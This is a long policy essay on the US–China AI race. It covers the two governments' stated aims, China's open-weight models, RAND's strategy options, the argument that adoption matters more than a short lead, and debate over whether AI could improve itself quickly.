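None of these terms limits how fast a company develops AI or how capable its models can become. The accord creates no new regulation, but leaves open putting the measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Dario Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility.

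Either a desire to beat China to superintelligence or a dislike of regulation would probably lead an administration to avoid a speed limit on AI, and Trump has given both reasons. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and according to Lim and Wen, he dismissed warnings of extinction as a "hoax" and suggested that slowing down would help China. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that in June Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Officials could use such reviews to learn what a model can do even if its developer never sells it.

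Readers can infer very little from the word "superintelligence" in the accord's title, because on the day of the signing Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. An American document about super intelligence written since then might concern anything from a machine that outperforms every human scientist to a chatbot that helps people renew their passports.

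### China's targets

The meaning of China's best-known AI target depends on the translation of one word. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, said that by 2030 China should reach a world-leading level in AI and become the world's *zhuyao* AI innovation centre. Translators often render *zhuyao* as "primary", and only one country can be the primary centre. But the word can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the State Council may have meant one major centre among several. Gabbard's claim about displacing the United States also gives 2030 as the date and fits the translation "primary", though the intelligence agencies may have other evidence for it.

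In the plan's opening sentence, the State Council listed building a first-mover advantage among its reasons for hurrying. This comes closer to describing the strategic prize than most of the American texts do. The plan's numerical targets, however, are industrial. By 2030, China's core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time, and related industries ten times as much. The mathematics of general AI is one research topic among many in the plan. Openness and open source form one of its four basic principles, so official support for open source is much older than Kimi K3.

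In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which measures success by use. The goal is for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council didn't say how to calculate these percentages, so officials will have some freedom to declare success. The policy covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. Unlike a first-mover advantage, 90% adoption in China would keep its value if the United States also reached 90%.

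In October 2025, the Chinese Communist Party published its recommendations for the five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026. The recommendations call for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Chinese officials often use this phrase, which sounds military in English, about industry. Here it refers to applications rather than to the most capable model.

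Osaji (2026) writes in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the five-year plan also centralizes control over where companies build data centres. Osaji sees this as a first step towards making training cheap enough for developers to give their models away. But a government preparing a national project to build AGI would also want that control.

In April 2023, the Politburo, the committee of the Chinese Communist Party's most senior leaders, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations usually render this as "artificial general intelligence", but Chinese writers also use the term for general-purpose models such as chatbots, which were new and popular that spring. The statement shows that the leadership cared about such systems, but it is weak evidence of a plan to reach human-level AI before anyone else.

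### How firmly Beijing supports open models

In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time, on the day Moonshot presented K3 there. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as translated in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many analysts see as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, AI and minerals. Xi promised to provide AI as an "international public good" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

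Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, was less diplomatic. It called for "another order" with an open-source AI system built by all countries together. On this view, China's reward is influence over the rules and over the countries that adopt its technology. China can pursue that influence without the world's best model, provided its model is good enough and cheap enough.

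However, Chinese companies may have adopted openness for their own reasons before the state praised it. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, attributes open release to commercial competition. In his account, Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted researchers, and MiniMax wanted software developers to build on its models. He adds that the state can still direct these companies when it thinks important interests are at stake.

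*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives more weight to national aims, citing geopolitical prestige and a wish to undermine American laboratories' revenue alongside low training costs. Commercial and national motives are compatible, because a company can publish a model to find customers while its government welcomes the damage to foreign competitors.

Beijing's support also has limits. Nine days before Xi's remarks, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026) notes that the options included barring public release. If the ministry did this, foreign users would have to use older models, and American laboratories would lose some of their cheapest competition.

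The talks are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the speech, because restrictions would reduce the influence Xi was trying to win. They suggest Beijing thinks a sufficiently capable model is more valuable if China keeps it than if China shares it. But CNAS also describes a worry that open models could spread dangerous abilities beyond Beijing's control, so the ministry may have been concerned about terrorists rather than American competitors.

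### Whether the two governments want the same thing

Graylin thinks US policymakers have misunderstood the race. He says they expect the first country to build AGI to gain a permanent advantage, whereas China concentrates on putting AI to use. He doubts that there is a finish line and argues that competitors would soon copy any breakthrough.

Graylin describes the AI race between the United States and China as a stag hunt, an example from game theory. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, which feeds each of them for four weeks. A hunter who goes after hares gets a week's food whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter should therefore go for the stag only if the chance that the other will help is more than one in four. Graylin thinks the United States is hunting the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares.

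The stag hunt comparison assumes that neither country can win alone, which is the point in dispute. People who believe in a decisive advantage think a lone hunter might catch the stag. If that hunter could keep all eight weeks' food, hunting the stag alone would be better than hunting hares whenever the chance of success was above one in eight. Graylin also argues that the two countries are playing a game with many rounds, so each can reward the other's cooperation and punish its cheating. That works only while both expect another round, and a country with a decisive advantage could refuse to keep playing.

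His evidence about armed forces is more useful. American approval of a model for classified military work can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If an American model is four months ahead of its open equivalent but takes a year to approve, a rival that can approve the open model in less than eight months will have it in service first. Slow approval would matter less for work that needs no new equipment or training, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's software.

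The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions China, contrary to Graylin's claim that neither country's plan from that month mentions the other. It has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies and requires tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. JPMorganChase describes two theories of victory, an American one based on the most capable models and a Chinese one based on deploying AI widely. These contrasts fit the two countries' spending better than they fit the official texts. The Trump administration wrote at length about adoption and exports, and China's State Council wanted a first-mover advantage as early as 2017.

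China may also have chosen its emphasis partly because it lacks chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A country that can't easily build the best model has a strong reason to play down the importance of having it. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and wide deployment together, so it may not have to choose.

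Some analysts suspect that China's real aims are military. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, and Liza Tobin described the contest in August 2025 as a race for control of the world economy and "military dominance", according to a summary in FDD's *Artificial intelligence*. In its 2017 plan, the State Council openly called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and weapons. But seeking AI for these uses does not necessarily mean that China expects one breakthrough to win a war.

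The evidence that the Chinese government aims to reach AGI first is more mixed. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, asked China's political advisory body in 2023 to give AGI the same importance as the country's early nuclear and satellite programmes. His position gives him an obvious interest in such a policy, and his request suggests that the government had not yet adopted it.

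China's handling of chip purchases, however, is evidence against a secret push to reach AGI within two or three years. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing required its companies to seek approval before buying them, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested none had yet been sold. A government trying to reach AGI that soon would surely have taken the chips. But one that expected a longer contest might refuse them to protect its own chipmakers, even if it also wanted to reach AGI first, so the refusal doesn't rule out a slower secret effort.

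### Planning without knowing the prize

RAND researchers accept that nobody yet knows what the prize is. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the research organization's strategy for an uncertain path to superintelligence, which tells the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. Its stated purpose is to secure an American advantage and also to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. The researchers compare seven possible strategies:

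| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above certain limits |
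| Deterrence | Stop its own frontier development and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

The best choice depends partly on whether a decisive advantage is possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance it is. If it is possible, a strategy of dominance is worth 100 and a strategy of preparedness is worth 40. If it isn't, they are worth 0 and 60. Choosing either strategy today has an expected value of 50. If the United States could find out first and then choose, it would get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80. Keeping both options open would be worth up to 30. The example leaves out the most difficult problem, which is that the best proof that a decisive advantage is possible might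 come only after someone has one.

Cheap open models make some of these strategies harder. The RAND researchers name the spread of AI as one reason a decisive advantage might be impossible, which would undermine a strategy of dominance. Deterrence also becomes harder, because no government can destroy every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments could still attack or restrict the large data centres that developers need to train the next one. Preparedness looks more attractive if dangerous abilities will spread anyway.

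Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer, but the accord partly supports his view because its safety checks are voluntary and companies can go as fast as they like.

### What a free model takes from each government

Cheap open models affect the official aims very differently. The table shows the effects of a free Chinese model about four months behind the best American one.

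| Official aim | Effect of the free model |
|---|---|
| United States: the largest AI ecosystem | Takes users away, unless American open models win them back |
| United States: military benefits | Gives rivals a similar tool, but not the chips or training to use it well |
| United States: doubling scientific productivity | Helps American scientists too, if their employers allow them to use it |
| China: more than 90% adoption by 2030 | Makes the target easier to reach |
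| China: world-leading AI by 2030 | Spreads Chinese influence but leaves the best model in American hands |
| China: AI as a public good | Is the main means of achieving the aim |

Cheap open models don't remove the prize that either government's documents define. They most threaten the US goal of dominance through the largest ecosystem, because a developer in Brazil or Indonesia who builds on Qwen, a Chinese model, isn't building on an American one. Even then, the advantage of having the largest ecosystem remains, but it shifts toward China.

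Free models can even intensify a contest for users. In a hypothetical market, 100 foreign software developers choose between an American and a Chinese model. They split evenly if both models are closed or both are free, but 70 choose the free one if only one is. Each country therefore gains 20 developers by making its model free, whatever its rival does. If both do so, each has 50 developers again and neither earns much from its model. A government can accept that result more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can, and it will want its country's next free model to come out before the rival's.

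A prize that depends on crossing some threshold of military superiority is different, because a free copy of a model could keep a rival within reach. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests he believes in such a prize, but his administration's published plans don't specify how large a lead would be enough, and neither do the Chinese targets. If either government has a figure in mind, it is probably classified.

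## The history of technology adoption and the case that cheap models calm racing

Perhaps neither government has said what lead would win the race because no lead would. On one reading of industrial history, a country gains power from a new technology by using it throughout its economy. That takes decades, so it matters little who had the technology first. If AI follows the same pattern, a free model four months behind the frontier gives a country almost everything it needs, and there is little point in racing to be first.

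### Machine tools and the rise of the United States

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding sets out this theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which have uses in many industries but bring their benefits only after people change how they work. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion (the spread of the technology among its users). He thinks people who study international politics too often stop at innovation and ignore how a technology spreads from a leading laboratory to a small firm in Iowa.

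Ding argues against an older theory, in which power goes to the country that first dominates a fast-growing new industry. Under that theory, the benefits should come early, in a few industries, to countries with excellent scientists. Ding expects them to come late, in many industries, to countries with large numbers of competent engineers.

One of his cases is the rise of the United States, which overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy in the decades before the First World War. Germany had followed the strategy implied by the older theory. By 1913 its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities were the best places to study chemistry. Germany grew quickly but didn't overtake the United States.

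Ding attributes the American success to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal precisely. With good enough tools, a factory could make parts so alike that workers no longer had to file each one to fit. American armouries developed the method for guns, and over several decades it spread to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, because factories making very different products needed to cut metal in similar ways.

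Britain also had early access to this technology. British engineers had invented many of the basic tools, and in the 1850s the British government sent officials to inspect American factories, then bought American machines for its rifle works at Enfield. But the method spread slowly through the rest of British industry. By Ding's figures, American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker in 1907 as British or German industry.

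He attributes the difference to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, professional bodies and standards that help large numbers of people use a technology. From 1862 Congress supported new colleges that taught practical engineering. In 1864 the toolmaker William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread that ordinary workshops could cut easily, and the US Navy and major railways soon adopted it.

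Ding also checks whether other technologies could explain the result. Electricity spread too late to do so. According to the economic historian Warren Devine, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. Ding examines two more industrial revolutions in the same way and also compares countries statistically between 1995 and 2020. Countries with more university expertise in software engineering tended to make wider use of computers.

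Three historical cases are not many, and the United States had other advantages. It had a huge home market, and its workers were expensive, which gave factory owners a reason to buy machines regardless of what the colleges taught. The theory also explains economic power over decades, so it doesn't rule out a country winning a war with a weapon that its enemy would have had a year later. In the interview, Ding acknowledges that innovation might matter a great deal for some technologies, such as new drugs.

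### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it and that it will change the economy over decades, since developing better methods, building useful products and getting them widely adopted each take time. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

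A month later they addressed the race directly in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear goal for the Manhattan Project because a successful test was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Companies could argue for years about whether they had built it, and hospitals, courts and factories would still have to work out how to use it.

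Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that a lead of a few months is critical. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so they think no country can keep its methods secret for long. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025, and thought America's more important advantages were in cloud computing, digitization and workforce training. The gap between models has probably narrowed since then, which strengthens this part of their case.

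They restated the thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay. They thought at the time that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

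By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were taking the possibility of AI self-improvement more seriously. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a research organization that will, among other things, look for early warnings of it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on the models. They write that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome these human and organizational limits.

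Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials and approval take eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, a drug reaches patients after nine years instead of twelve. The researchers want to know how to make the trials faster, and a better model alone can't settle that.

### Why a lead of months might be worth little

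According to the argument that cheap models calm the race, a country gets most of the value of AI from using it, and how well it uses AI depends on skills and institutions that take years to build. Open models also give every country nearly the same AI to work with, so the country with the best model gains little from having it a few months early.

An S-shaped adoption curve shows how this could work. Suppose that a leading country takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of the possible uses of AI. A follower relies on free models and starts four months later, but it has better-trained workers and takes only 15 years. If each country's odds of use grow at a steady rate, the follower catches up after

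4 × 20/(20 − 15) = 16 months.

Ten years after the leading country starts adopting AI, AI does 50% of what it could do in that country and 65% of what it could do in the follower. If both countries took 20 years to adopt it, the follower would never trail by more than about two percentage points.

Open models strengthen the argument by keeping the delay short. With a delay of two years, the follower would need eight years to catch up. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but the best open developers may stop publishing, as Alderson predicts. The example also assumes that a better model doesn't itself speed up adoption. An agent that could rewrite a hospital's software and train its staff might cut adoption time from 20 years to five.

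If second place is nearly as good as first, racing should lose its appeal. In RAND's two-country model, with the numbers used earlier, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back loses 10 and gains a fifth of the difference in value between first and second place. When first place is worth 100 and second place 95, that gain is only 1.

This reasoning works better for countries than for companies. The United States benefits when an American hospital uses AI well, whoever made the model, but OpenAI benefits only if the hospital uses OpenAI's model. A company could therefore accept Ding's argument about national power and still want to sell the best model on the market next month. But if adoption is the hard part, companies should put more effort into helping customers use AI. OpenAI already sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

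### What the adoption figures show

Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies saw some effect on operating profit from AI, and that this share had stopped growing.

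The Census Bureau survey counts firms, giving a corner shop the same weight as Walmart, while Gallup counts workers, who may use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI. Both surveys found that use was much more common than heavy use.

The figures are evidence against the idea that a better or cheaper model transforms the economy as soon as it appears. Many cheap models were available in 2026, yet three-quarters of businesses used none, so price is probably not the main obstacle. This supports the claim that skills and organization determine how fast businesses adopt AI. It also weakens the case that open models do much to reduce the value of a short lead, because slow adoption would make such a lead worth little even without them.

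A quarter of businesses adopting AI in four years looks fast compared with electric motors, which took about 20 years to go from 5% of factory power to half. But it looks slow compared with the progress of the models themselves, which went from writing passable essays to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same period. The comparison with model progress matters more for the race, because a four-month lead is worth little if adoption takes ten years or more.

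Narayanan and Kapoor warn against inferring too much from the number of people who can use a product. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but many may do very little with its products. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it to check a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

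Low averages can also mislead, because a small number of companies may be changing quickly while most barely change. Much of Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 came from customers who already used Claude. McKinsey's figure doesn't settle this either, because it counts the companies that report an effect on profit and doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a company's competitors adopt the same tools, it may also have to pass its savings on to customers, so AI could make it more productive without raising its profit.

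The surveys also don't test the most worrying version of the strategic prize, because they cover ordinary American businesses. An army or an AI laboratory could gain a great deal from a new model before any of those businesses had used it.

### The open-weight letter

In July 2026, more than 200 organizations, most of them technology companies, made the case for adoption in a letter to policymakers. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Its signers say that people will judge American leadership by whether AI spreads into every sector, not by one frontier model, and that "America wins the AI era by diffusing it" into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open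 models.

Most of the signers would profit from this kind of leadership. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, which open models also need. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out data centres. Together AI and Fireworks AI serve open models. DoorDash and Uber buy AI and would like to pay less for it. A shift to open models would move money from model developers to the owners of chips and servers, as in Wing VC's example.

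OpenAI, Google and Meta signed too, although all three keep their best models closed. They gave up little by signing, because the letter includes no request that they publish anything and leaves "genuine frontier problems" to the most capable models. Anthropic did not sign.

The signers' interests don't make them wrong. Ding, who had no comparable commercial interest, reached a similar view of national power from the history of machine tools. But the letter is weak evidence that the companies have stopped caring about the frontier, since several signers were spending tens of billions of dollars to stay at the frontier. It also leaves out the last step of the calming argument, because the signers redefine winning but still want America to win.

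### Adoption as a race of its own

If adoption decides which country leads, governments may race to spread their technology instead. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argues that the United States shouldn't count on its models staying ahead of China's and should make the spread of AI its main source of strength. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, expects the winner to be the country whose chips, models and software spread through cloud contracts, standards bodies and public institutions. Beijing's target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 could also be a way to compete through adoption.

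Screw threads show how long a standard can last. Britain used a thread designed by Joseph Whitworth, and American and British bolts remained incompatible until the two countries and Canada agreed on a common thread in 1948. A country that persuades others to build on its AI might also keep them as users for a long time. In RAND's simulation of two economies, wider use also improves the technology, so an early lead in adoption can grow.

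But open models may be a poor way to hold on to users. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026) compares them with Chinese air conditioners, which sold out across Europe during the summer's heatwaves because they were cheap and available. China keeps its advantage in manufacturing because the factories and suppliers stay there. By contrast, a company in Madrid that downloads an open model can run it on its own chips and train it further on its own data, so much of what the company learns stays in Madrid.

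In a race for adoption, governments could win users with training courses, cheap electricity and reliable products, none of which requires the most capable model. They might also loosen rules on how people use AI. That would still be racing, but compared with a race to automate research, it would put less pressure on laboratories to build the next model before anyone knows how to control it.

### A technology that helps to improve itself

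None of Ding's cases involves a technology that could do the work of its own inventors. Engineers have used machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better chips, but people still came up with the ideas. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that some observers see the start of this process in laboratories today, while others see people using ordinary tools.

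A laboratory can automate its research without waiting for slower adopters of AI, such as hospitals and schools, because it needs no regulator's approval, writes its own software and can reorganize its staff in a week. OpenAI's researchers already use far more AI than most American employees do. Dean Ball predicted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

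Kapoor and colleagues respond that they see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI research use the easily checked kind. When their own project gave frontier agents open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The recent mathematical proofs don't contradict this, because a computer can check a proof.

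How much this gap slows a laboratory depends on how much of its research is easy to check. Suppose 70% is, and AI does that part ten times as fast while people do the rest at the old speed. The work then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would go only 3.3 times as fast, which is a large gain but not an explosion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly accepts that AI is improving itself but doubts that this leads to a sudden take-off. The limit would disappear if agents learned to do the open-ended part too, which is why Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.

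The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. These claims are separate, because research could speed up enormously inside one company while the rest of the economy took 20 years to catch up. The company would then have an extraordinary technology that few people used, and the technology's value as a strategic prize would depend on whether those few could do something decisive with it.

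Some uses of AI need only a few people. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography mattered to governments immediately, though no business had changed how it worked. According to an essay in Lawfare, a temporary lead still brings minimal rewards, because weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them and digital ones will spread faster. This is convincing about long-term influence. But the essay acknowledges that new weapons can give a temporary advantage on the battlefield, and getting the weapon later may not help a country that has lost a war in the meantime.

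In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their prediction about jobs, which depends on slow adoption, from their case on misuse, which depends instead on society building better defences. So even if they are right about the economy, a hostile state could use a short lead to do serious damage to a country that hadn't built those defences.

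### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Countries and companies race for the prize they expect. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

RAND's model shows how a country that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage can draw a sceptical rival into a race. Suppose the sceptic values first place at 100 and second place at 95, and expects its rival to accelerate. The added risk of disaster lowers the sceptic's expected value by 10 whatever it does. It can then expect 86.5 if it keeps to the normal pace and 87.5 if it accelerates, so it joins a race that it considers nearly pointless. But it gains only 1 by joining, so it would stay out if accelerating also cost it 2 in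 chips and electricity. A small prize therefore makes it easier to resist a rival's enthusiasm, even if the rival still wants to race.

Belief in the prize also affects laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials cited the competition for technological leadership to argue against AI safeguards. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. If a lead of a few months is worth little, a country loses little by spending that time on safety tests, but officials who expect the winner to dominate the century will see the delay as reckless.

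For companies, a widespread belief can create part of the prize. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that seems to lead in AI may find it easier to win customers and hire researchers, and that some of its stock market value may rest on its promise to build AGI. Its executives could privately agree with Ding and still race because their investors disagree with him.

Free models could change these beliefs, but not always in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025 that capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lead. Six months later, the White House published a plan to win a race for "global dominance".
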